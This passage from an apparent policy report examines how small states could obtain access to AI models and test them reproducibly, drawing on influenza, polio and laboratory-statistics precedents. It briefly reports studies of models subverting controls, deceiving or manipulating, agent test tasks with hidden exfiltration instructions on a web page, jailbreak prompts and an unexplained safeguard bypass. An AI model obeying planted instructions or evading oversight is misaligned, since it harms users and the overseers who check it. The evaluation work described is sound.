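- the hidden instructions, settings and filters, and any other models that may answer instead
- the documents and tools the assistant can use, such as the ministry's list of clinics
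- every question and full answer, with the date and time
- anything the testers could not examine.

Kalkar and colleagues want a similar record for every evaluation, and would not automatically apply a finding to a new version of the system or to another country.

A laboratory cannot compute a hash for a model that stays on the developer's computers. It can ask the developer to confirm the version in writing, then check by asking the tested and live assistants the same questions. Suppose the laboratory picks one heart-attack case in advance and asks each assistant about it 20 times. The tested assistant recommends an ambulance 19 times and the live one 9 times. If the two behaved alike, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 800 comparisons, so the laboratory should assume something has changed. Similar answers would be weaker evidence that nothing has changed,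 since the two might still differ on untested cases. The contract should therefore require the developer to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available for comparison.

### The company agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

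METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories defined beforehand, but it also decides what falls into them, as EconoTimes notes. Anthropic's examples, quoted by Dmytro Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, include customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

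The first large report from inside Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could share its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

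An October review had stricter formal terms, which let Anthropic veto it or redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report no redactions and no changed conclusions in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they had seen only the company's internal risk report and so had fewer secrets to reveal. A laboratory that negotiates for deeper access should expect more redactions, and its member governments will have to take more of its conclusions on trust. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving organisations that use a model the findings about their own setting, without the developer's trade secrets. The ministry could then read more than the public does.

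OpenAI's agreements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also provide for a secure workspace at the company, a way to resolve disputes, and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

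Two of the assessors have described their part. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

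OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the newsletter writer Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

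Small jurisdictions can read the resulting reports when they choose a product built on one of these models, but they could not easily copy the arrangement. Apollo's project alone will take 24 person-months, as much as the island ministry's two machine-learning employees work in a year. The assessors are studying the companies' models and safety practices, but none has announced a test of medical advice in a small language.

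### How governments gain and lose access

The European Union has a legal right of access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks at European level, or to check whether the developer complies with the law if the developer's documents are not enough to judge this. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It may also appoint independent experts to do the testing, and these could include a shared laboratory.

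A national authority investigating a high-risk AI system, such as one that triages emergency patients, may be unable to get the information it needs about the underlying model. Article 75 lets it ask the Commission's AI Office to obtain that information, and the Office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Malta would benefit from this more than Germany, which has more staff and influence to pursue a developer itself.

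The United Kingdom relies on developers' consent to test their AI systems. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the British AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. The refusal concerned the British government and the institute. A shared laboratory with less money and experience would have even less influence over developers.

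In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, partly because of what happened to Anthropic that month.

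On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two models that Anthropic had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both. Someone had found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government, according to Masnick. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

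A laboratory testing either Anthropic model would have had to stop for 19 days, and a clinic whose software depended on one of them would have needed a replacement at once. No foreign government had a vote in the decision. Small jurisdictions should therefore ask every supplier which model it would switch to if its current one became unavailable, and have the laboratory test that model too.

### How influenza samples became a bargaining chip

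Influenza laboratories have also argued about access, but in their case countries had the virus samples that companies needed. National influenza centres collect samples from patients and send some to WHO collaborating centres, such as those in Atlanta, London and Melbourne. Scientists compare the viruses, and twice a year WHO recommends which strains vaccine makers should use. For decades countries supplied the samples without asking for anything specific in return.

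By the end of 2006, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesian officials then learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without their permission. The officials expected richer countries to buy most of the supply if a pandemic came. In early 2007 the government announced that it had stopped sharing H5N1 samples, and afterwards it sent only a few.

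Indonesia's complaint was fair, but withholding the viruses was dangerous for Indonesians too. Without recent samples, foreign scientists could not properly check whether H5N1 was adapting to spread between people or whether experimental vaccines still matched it.

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of negotiation. They agreed to share influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic. A company that wants such a virus from the network must sign a contract with WHO, and makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, they can donate at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine they produce, reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also make annual payments.

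The framework does not cover seasonal influenza, and COVID-19 did not trigger the promised deliveries because it is not influenza. The contracts apply to physical samples, so a company that can make a vaccine from a published genetic sequence may never need to sign a contract. An AI agreement could have a similar gap if it covered only models that developers send to a laboratory, since most developers keep their models on their own computers.

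### What small states could offer a developer

Indonesia could bargain because nobody else could supply its viruses. Small states do not control the AI models, but they can offer their clinicians' judgements and their hospitals' reports of what went wrong after launch, which a developer cannot easily get elsewhere. A developer might also value dealing with one laboratory instead of twenty ministries, because each separate test takes up its engineers' and lawyers' time.

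The developer will want its secrets protected in return for access. Testing bodies attract attackers. In March, someone stole a key to public AI models from METR and used up a large amount of its credit (METR, 2026). In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A laboratory will have to pay for good security before it can ask for unreleased models.

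Because a developer could train on any test cases it receives, the ministry should supply some for practice and keep the rest secret. In return, it should ask the developer for access that lets the laboratory run tests itself, including the right to repeat a test after the first report. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped with the cybersecurity analysis, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues warn that such a division of work can leave a country contributing data and expertise while others keep control of the infrastructure.

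### Bargaining together

Twenty countries of the island's size together have about six million inhabitants, roughly as many as Denmark. If they all refused to admit a triage product until the laboratory could test it, the developer would lose more business than if the island refused alone. It could still decide that six million people are not worth the trouble and leave all twenty countries without the product. Britain has more than ten times as many people and still did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Market size is likely to give countries more leverage over a company that sells medical software than over the developer of a leading general model.

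Governments need less coordination to set procurement conditions, because each ministry can attach the same terms to its own purchases. Small states in the Eastern Caribbean have bought medicines jointly since the 1980s, so they have experience running shared tenders. A tender for an AI system could require the supplier to provide a test copy of the complete product, give notice of changes and allow the test results to be published.

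The main difficulty is that the seller may not have what the laboratory needs. The triage company may rent its model from a larger developer and know little about how it works. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside contractor for data from its automated system, and failed to give the state's auditors credible and complete data on time. Before signing, a ministry should find out whether the seller can provide the access it promises. Governments also cannot use procurement to get access to the chatbots that people consult on their own phones.

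A treaty could give the laboratory a right of access to any system sold in the member states, including those that governments do not buy, but this right would be hard to enforce. The EU can threaten a fine based on a company's worldwide turnover because few developers want to leave its market, but a developer with no office and few customers on the islands could ignore a penalty. The developer's home government could also forbid access, as the American order of June 2026 showed.

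The influenza framework binds companies through standard contracts, although it is not itself a treaty. Small states could begin the same way, with an access contract that every ministry uses in its next tender. The contract should name an arbitrator to settle disputes over access, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, and should allow the laboratory to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If ministries then refuse to buy any system that receives such a report, a developer gains nothing by withholding information.

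## Getting two laboratories to the same answer

Suppose the developer gives two laboratories the same access to the triage assistant. One reports that the assistant sends 95% of emergencies to hospital, and the other reports 88%. The ministry cannot tell from these numbers whether the assistant's answers vary between runs or the laboratories tested it differently. Chemists and medical laboratories have long measured these two sources of variation separately.

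### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory tests the same sample several times within a short period, with the same method, staff and equipment. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories test the sample. Statisticians express both as variances (a variance is the square of the standard deviation), and a simple formula connects them:

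reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose several laboratories measure lead in identical bottles of water. Within each laboratory, repeated results have a standard deviation of 0.3 micrograms per litre, so the repeatability variance is 0.09. The laboratories' long-run averages also differ, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a variance of 0.16. The reproducibility variance is the sum of the two, 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Two results from the same laboratory will differ by more than 0.8 micrograms per litre only about one time in twenty, but for results from two different laboratories that limit is 1.4.

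If a laboratory tests its bottle nine times and averages the results, the repeatability part shrinks from 0.09 to 0.01. The between-laboratory part stays at 0.16, because the laboratory repeats its own habits and faults every time. A ministry therefore learns little about whether it can trust a number from hearing that the laboratory repeated the test many times.

AI test results vary in both ways. Most models choose their words partly at random, and testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. The International Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, July 2026) warns that answers vary even at zero, for example because the company running the model processes questions in batches. Differences between laboratories come from the instructions they give the model, the length of answer they allow, the software they use and how they score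 the answers.

### Uniform and stable reference materials

To find out how much laboratories differ, an organiser has to give them all the same thing to measure. A reference material is a substance that is uniform and stable enough for this purpose. If some vials of blood serum contain more of a hormone than others, even laboratories with perfect methods will get different results. If the hormone decays in the heat during a long flight across the Pacific, the laboratory that receives it will report too little and look incompetent.

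Producers check uniformity by measuring several vials from the batch, and stability by storing some warm for months. The material should also behave like the samples laboratories normally test, since a method can work on purified hormone in water and fail on blood.

In December 2020, WHO adopted a reference material for COVID-19 antibodies, made from the pooled plasma of people who had recovered. Until then, laboratories had reported antibody levels in their own units, which made vaccine trials hard to compare. When the stock ran low, WHO calibrated a second batch against the first so that the units stayed the same.

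### The mathematics test of November 2024

The International Network's first joint testing exercise came close to a reproducibility study. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published. They chose old public tests on which leading models already scored near the maximum, because they wanted to learn how to test together and did not expect to learn anything new about the model.

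One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, each with a number as its answer. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same eight examples. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the share of correct answers:

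| Institute | First result | After the teams aligned their methods |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% (± 0.6) | no change listed |
| United States | 96.4% (± 0.5) | no change listed |

Chance cannot explain Singapore's first result. The test has 1,319 questions. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 0.5 percentage points for the American score and 0.8 for the Singaporean one. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.5² + 0.8²), or about 1 point. The actual difference was 6.5 points, which would arise by chance less than once in a billion comparisons. Even this overstates the probability, because both teams asked the same questions, so neither could have drawn an easier set.

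The teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the differences to two settings: how their software extracted the final number from an answer, and how long an answer could be. A program written to match "1250" may mark "$1,250" as wrong, and a low length limit may cut off an answer before the model gives its final number. After Singapore corrected these settings, its score rose by 6.3 points, or about 83 questions.

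The standard deviation of the three institutes' scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. Three laboratories are too few for a precise estimate, but nearly all of the original disagreement came from the testers. The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points, about two standard errors. The British team's choice of worked examples may account for some of that difference.

The same fault would matter more in a triage test. The model appeared to get 10.1% of the problems wrong in Singapore's first result, and 3.8% in the corrected one. A ministry that received only the first figure might have rejected a good product. Software can also score a model too high. If it searches for the word "ambulance", it will give full marks to an assistant that tells a heart-attack patient not to call one.

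The teams deliberately wrote different instructions for a reading test, and their scores were almost ten points apart. Only the American team ran a third test, which covered general knowledge in fourteen languages. It found the model much weaker in Yoruba and Swahili than in English, but the worked examples were all in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

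### Ten languages

The second exercise examined whether models that behave safely in English also do so in other languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) dates the exercise to 10 February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

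Singapore's institute tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts, though the institute used only part of it in some languages. Some prompts were requests for help with violent or non-violent crime, invasions of privacy or copyright violations. Others were jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Native speakers judged whether each response was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

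On average they accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and all languages came within about 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

The models often answered in a different language from the prompt. One answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score largely reflected its English answers. Translation also changed the meaning of some prompts. An English prompt asked the model to forge someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying, and the model responded differently.

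Local law mattered too. The Canadian reviewer of the Cantonese answers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a request for the full poem, meant to test copyright protection, was harmless there. Two laboratories could run this test identically and both get an answer that is wrong for Canada.

The exercise included some checks on repeatability and reproducibility. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, considered the results consistent enough, and used one run for the analysis. Japan and Australia separately ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different computer systems. But Vij and colleagues do not compare those results with Singapore's, so they give no figure for the variance between laboratories.

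### When a model scores the answers

People take a long time to read thousands of answers, so testers increasingly use another AI model to score them. In the second exercise, a third model scored every response, and its scores differed from the human ones in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages the rate was 5% or less. The most common disagreement came when the scoring model accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

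An overall rate of disagreement can hide how badly automated scoring performs on dangerous answers. The Japanese institute published a full breakdown for 400 responses from each model:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the scoring model also rejected | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable responses that the scoring model rejected | 0 | 0 |

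The scoring model and people disagreed on whether the first model's responses were acceptable in only 10% of cases, but the scoring model accepted 40 of the 81 responses that people rejected. It would have reported that 90% of the responses were acceptable, when people accepted 80%.

In this case a laboratory could have trusted every rejection and had people read the remaining 748 responses. It could also have used a small human sample to correct the automated score, one of the techniques that NAAIMES suggests. People score 100 randomly chosen responses, and the laboratory subtracts the average difference between their scores and the automated ones. With the Japanese figures and thousands of automated scores, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 3 points, compared with 4 points for the 100 human scores alone. The laboratory would need fewer human scores for the same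 precision, but it would still need people who speak the language.

Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and one of them sometimes reached a different verdict on a second reading. The Japanese reviewers could see which model had written a response and how the scoring model had rated it, which may have made them more likely to agree with that rating. The true disagreement in Japanese could therefore be higher than 18.9%.

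### AI agents

An AI agent uses tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task in several steps. The Network tested agents in its third exercise, half of which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other half hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the results on 17 July 2025, when the Network's members met in Vancouver.

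For the first half, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The tools were simulated, so an agent could try to transfer stolen money without moving real money. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a web page with hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger.

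A larger closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% across languages. A smaller model with published weights averaged 23%, ranging from about 14% to 35%. These figures mix safety with ability. An agent failed if it helped a criminal, but also if it refused an innocent request or could not operate the tools. About 30% of the innocent English tasks ended in such breakdowns. To judge safety, the ministry would need the two kinds of failure counted separately.

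Two other models scored the agents' work. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model's verdicts differed from the human reviewers' in about 23% of cases on average, and the other's in about 28%. These rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for the first model and from 23% to 41% for the second. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The scoring models were usually too lenient. In one task, for example, they treated a transfer from stolen bank accounts as innocent. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the human reviewers.

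The Kiswahili result shows that a scoring model's record on one test may not hold on another. In the second exercise, automated and human scores for Kiswahili had differed in 5% of cases or fewer. The scoring models, tasks and procedures all changed between the exercises, and this time the organisers kept the automated scores apart from the sheets that reviewers filled in. Any of these changes could have raised the disagreement. Tens of millions of people speak Kiswahili, and automated scoring would probably do no better in the language of an island with 300,000 inhabitants. The ministry should plan for human scoring until its own comparison shows that it can do without it.

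The hacking half showed more clearly how repeatable the results were. Testers in the UK, the EU and Australia gave two models practice puzzles in which the agent breaks into a computer to find hidden text. They used 40 hard puzzles from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode, and ran each ten times. One model was inconsistent on 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, solving each on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model was inconsistent on 45.

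If each of those 45 puzzles were a coin toss, the score from a single attempt at every puzzle would have a standard deviation of √(45 × 0.25)/79, or 4.2 percentage points. Averaging ten attempts would reduce that to 1.3 points. A laboratory that tried each puzzle once could easily report a five-point change after an update that had no effect on performance. In practice, the testers found that most of the gain in certainty came from the first five attempts.

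The teams also varied the settings one at a time. Removing one tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature worsened the results of one of the two models. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but UK AISI identifies it as Model F in its summary, so anyone reusing the finding has to check the data.

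Faults in the test computers, such as missing files, turned up in 13% to 40% of the failed attempts. The puzzles could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have made the scores too low. Two laboratories with different faults will get different results even if they use the same puzzles and settings.

The whole Network does not seem to have run a fourth exercise. Japan AISI's *活動(International)*, a list of the institute's international activities up to May 2026, includes no joint testing after the reports of July 2025. Two members, Korea and Singapore, have continued on their own. Their institutes tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine office tasks when nobody is attacking them, according to *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026).

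### What the Network agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls preliminary. As AISI lists them, evaluators should decide beforehand what they want to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. They should match the test's settings to its purpose, check the quality of their own work, report each evaluation separately, and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can understand. The remaining point concerns languages and cultures.

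The July guidance goes into much more detail, and several of its recommendations would have prevented problems in the joint exercises. It recommends that evaluators run a few questions and read the answers before they pay for the full test. They should record the automated scores, the company that hosts the model and the exact version of the test code, as well as the model version, settings and full answers. If a model scores the answers, people should check a representative sample.

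NAAIMES separates scoring from the way testers obtain the answers. Scoring rules should always be the same for the models being compared. Instructions to the model may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do, since wording that suits one model may confuse another. For the triage assistant, though, every laboratory should use the same realistic messages, because patients will type whatever they like.

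Testers should not adjust their instructions using the questions that produce the final score. NAAIMES suggests two to five questions for first experiments, then 70% to 80% of the rest for adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final test. It says these percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute numbers matter more. If the ministry kept a quarter of its 200 invented patients for the final test, it would have 50, perhaps 10 of them emergencies. An assistant could handle all 10 correctly and still miss up to 26% of emergencies in general (the 95% upper limit). But the ministry is buying a finished product and has no instructions to adjust, so it can use all 200 for the final test.

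The guidance covers only existing tests that software scores automatically. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents and studies of how people use AI, and it doesn't explain how to write new tests or interpret results. The ministry would most need help with those last two tasks, because nobody has built a triage test in its national language and somebody must decide what score is good enough.

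In February the members had also left several questions open:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured behaviour could cause harm
- what evaluators should do first when money and time are short
- how much they should publish
- how strictly report templates should fix the format
- how to test complete AI systems as well as the models inside them.

Individual institutes have since answered some of these, but their answers are not Network policy. According to AISI, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about material that could help attackers or spoil a test. Singapore's institute has written about testing complete systems, with realistic test environments and a mix of automated and human scoring. The Network plans to address agents next. The July guidance leaves open two questions that matter especially to poor laboratories: whether a cheaper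 version of a test is acceptable, and which recommended steps they may skip.

### What could serve as a reference material for AI

None of this gives laboratories a common object to check themselves against. The July guidance comes closest when it recommends using the questions set aside for first experiments to compare early results with the developer's scores or other published ones. Five questions would usually miss a fault like Singapore's, which affected about 6.3% of the questions. A random sample of five would have included at least one affected question only 28% of the time, compared with 96% for a sample of fifty.

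A model with published weights is one candidate for the reference material. Every laboratory can download the same file and verify it with a hash, so the weights are more uniform and stable than any serum. But the same model can answer differently depending on who runs it, as happened with the commercial Llama services. Llama 3.1 405B also needs about 810 gigabytes of memory at its original precision, more than a common server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold, so a small laboratory might have to use a compressed version. The reference material would therefore have to include the software, its settings and the degree of compression, or be a much smaller model.

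Another candidate is a stored set of transcripts with agreed scores. The organiser saves, say, 300 conversations between patients and a triage assistant, and several doctors score each one. Each laboratory then applies its own scoring method to the same conversations. This is cheap, needs no access to a model and isolates the scoring step. It would have exposed how Singapore's software read the answers, but not the length limit, which took effect while the model was writing. The organiser should keep conversations on which the doctors disagree and record how they voted, because a scoring method that reports high confidence on those cases also has a problem.

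Laboratories that have seen the agreed scores can tune their methods to match them, so the organiser may prefer to keep the transcripts secret. Laboratories could instead submit their scoring programs for the organiser to run, as competitors did in Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* in autumn 2026. Those programs predicted whether an AI system had answered a question correctly, and the organisers ran them against recorded responses that they had never released. A laboratory's scoring program would have to run entirely on the organiser's computers, because a program that called a commercial model would send the secret transcripts to the company that runs it.

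To test agents, laboratories could share a packaged set of tasks, simulated tools and target computers, with every piece of software at a specified version. The package should include a script known to solve each task. If the script fails in one laboratory, the fault lies in that laboratory's set-up, and its staff can repair it before they test an agent. The simulations must also resemble real tools. In the third exercise, a simulated search function for the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept ordinary search commands, which agents kept using.

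All three candidates go stale, in different ways:

| Candidate | Leaked material | Saturation | Changes in hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The weights cannot absorb new leaks, but may already contain questions published before training | Newer models behave so differently that a correct result for the old one shows little | New chips, software or compression alter the answers |
| Stored transcripts | Developers may train scoring models on the agreed scores | Every scoring method gets the easy cases right | The text stays the same, but a provider may replace the scoring model |
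| Fixed test environment | People publish solutions, and agents may recognise the test | Agents solve every task | Online files disappear and old software stops running |

Saturation is less of a problem for checking laboratories than for ranking models. GSM8K was nearly saturated in 2024 and still revealed Singapore's fault, because the fault turned correct answers into wrong ones. A test on which the model scores 99% is much less likely to reveal software that accepts wrong answers, because the model gives so few of them. A reference set should therefore include many wrong answers.

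The agreed scores can also become outdated even if the text stays the same. If doctors change their advice on which patients with chest pain should go to hospital, a triage answer that was correct may become wrong. The organiser needs to date each score and have doctors review it regularly.

Before retiring a worn-out question set, the organiser should test the new set against it, as WHO did with its antibody plasma. If three frozen models score 70%, 80% and 90% on the old questions and 60%, 71% and 81% on the new ones, the new set is about nine or ten points harder. Without this comparison, the ministry might conclude that the assistant had got worse when the test had got harder.

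Transcripts are the best starting point for a small shared laboratory because they cost little to store and any member can contribute them. In a few days, the island's clinicians could score 100 of the assistant's answers in the national language. Any foreign laboratory that offered to test the assistant would then have to show that its scores agreed with the clinicians', including on answers that could kill someone.

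## Checking whether a laboratory gets the right answer

If the island's clinicians agree on the right scores for 100 of the assistant's answers, the ministry can check laboratories' scores against theirs. Someone still has to send laboratories the answers without the clinicians' scores, set a pass mark and decide what happens to a laboratory that fails. The polio network has run proficiency tests like this since the 1990s.

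### Ten unknown samples

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of External Molecular Proficiency Testing* (2024) describes how the network tested laboratories in 2021 and 2022 on the step where they identify which kind of poliovirus they have grown. CDC designed the test panels, and a partner organisation dried, packed and shipped the material. Each panel had ten tubes, labelled Unknown A to J. They contained laboratory-made copies of viral genetic material, which cannot infect anyone. Some copies matched wild poliovirus, and others matched vaccine viruses, with or without mutations. A tube could also hold a mixture, a related virus or only water.

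CDC made five versions of the panel, each with its own random selection of contents, and did not tell laboratories which version they had received. If CDC distributed the versions evenly, any two laboratories had about a one in five chance of receiving the same one, so copying a neighbour's answers would usually have produced a wrong report.

Staff ran their usual test kits on the ten tubes, interpreted the curves and filled in a standard form. They sent CDC the form and the raw data from the machine. With the raw data, a CDC expert could tell whether a wrong answer came from a badly set-up machine, a misread curve or a mistake on the form. The expert gave a score out of 100 and explained every deduction. Laboratories could also lose points for reporting late or skipping a required follow-up test. The pass mark was 90, and only one submission counted for the year.

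Laboratories that failed had to find the cause with help from their regional coordinator and CDC. Some practised on stored data from earlier runs. Most then received a second panel, and coordinators encouraged those that failed again to attend training.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories invited | 123 | 129 |
| Submitted results | 118 | 127 |
| Passed at the first attempt | 105 | 118 |
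| Failed at the first attempt | 13 | 9 |
| Passed a second panel | 8 | 7 |

The paper gives pass rates of 86% for 2021 and 91.5% for 2022, counting all invited laboratories, including the few that sent no results. Among laboratories that submitted results, 89% passed in 2021 and 93% in 2022. A coordinator who wants to know what share of laboratories showed their competence in a given year should use the lower figures.

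The share of laboratories that made reporting errors rose from 9% in 2021 to about 14% in 2022. These errors, such as naming the wrong type of virus or leaving out part of a mixture, had little to do with chemistry. Errors in setting up the test fell from 26 to 13 over the same period. An AI laboratory can also make mistakes after the test has been run, as happened in 2024 when software at Singapore's laboratory misread correct answers.

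A laboratory could score 100 on the panel without showing that it could detect small amounts of virus, a weakness the organisers acknowledge. They had tried to include samples with less virus, but some of CDC's own tests could not detect them reliably, so they kept the concentrations high.

Earlier tests were harder than the laboratories' routine work. According to CDC's *Status of the Global Laboratory Network for Poliomyelitis Eradication, 1994-1996*, national laboratories correctly identified only 332 of 500 test samples (66%) between 1994 and 1996, when the goal was 80%. They got 90% right when a sample contained one type of poliovirus but only 33% when it contained three. Nearly half the test samples contained more than one virus, compared with 5% to 20% of patients' samples. When a sample contained any poliovirus, the laboratories detected it 92% of the time, so they could still send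 the virus to a regional laboratory, where specialists could separate the mixture.

The island's ministry could mark its own two employees in a similar way. They should get full marks for answering a hard case with "we can't settle this, send it to the shared laboratory".

Laboratories also seem to improve once someone tests them. Rej (1995), in *Performance in Proficiency Testing*, reports that when New York State began testing its laboratories on two hormones, 19 laboratories failed the first round for one of the hormones and six failed the second, four months later. Some of the weak laboratories had improved and others had stopped offering the test, both of which benefited patients.

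### Scoring a number

The polio tubes have right and wrong answers. When a laboratory reports a number, the organiser needs a rule for how far off it may be, and the usual one is the z score:

z = (laboratory result − assigned value) / permitted standard deviation

The permitted standard deviation is the spread the organiser would accept among competent laboratories. ISO's 2022 standard *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* gives the customary limits. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a reason to look for a cause, and a score of 3 or more calls for corrective action.

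Suppose a bottle of water contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre, the permitted standard deviation is 0.5, and a laboratory reports 11.2. Its error of 1.2 divided by 0.5 gives a z score of 2.4, so its staff should check their equipment. They may find nothing wrong, because if a competent laboratory's results have a standard deviation of 0.5, about one in twenty will have a z score above 2 or below -2 by chance. Only about one in 370 will have a z score above 3 or below -3.

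The three institutes that tested Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 were comparing methods, not marking each other, but their results on one test show how much depends on the assigned value. The test, SQuAD 2.0, consists of questions about short passages, including some questions that cannot be answered from the passage. The score, called F1, measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

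According to Singapore AISI, the British team gave the model basic instructions and no worked examples. The Singapore team gave it basic instructions and four examples. The American team gave no examples but asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving detailed instructions for this test. The z scores below use a permitted standard deviation of 2.5 points, chosen for illustration.

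| Institute | F1 score | z if the mean (77.8) is correct | z if the median (77.5) is correct | z if the American score (82.7) is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 77.5 | −0.13 | 0.00 | −2.08 |
| United Kingdom | 73.3 | −1.81 | −1.68 | −3.76 |
| United States | 82.7 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 0.00 |

If the organiser uses the mean as the assigned value, all three pass. If it uses the median, which is only a third of a point lower, the American institute exceeds the limit and has to explain its result, even though it had put the most work into its prompts. If the organiser treats the American score as correct, the British institute has to take corrective action and Singapore has to investigate.

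Comparing each laboratory with the mean also makes an unusual result look less unusual, because the mean includes that result. The American score was 7.3 points above the mean of the other two, which would give a z score of 2.92. Including the American score in the mean reduces the gap by a third, to 4.9 points, and lowers the z score to 1.95.

An organiser might be tempted to calculate the permitted standard deviation from the participants' results as well. With few laboratories, this makes the test nearly useless. If n laboratories take part and the organiser uses their ordinary mean and standard deviation, no z score can exceed

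(n − 1)/√n

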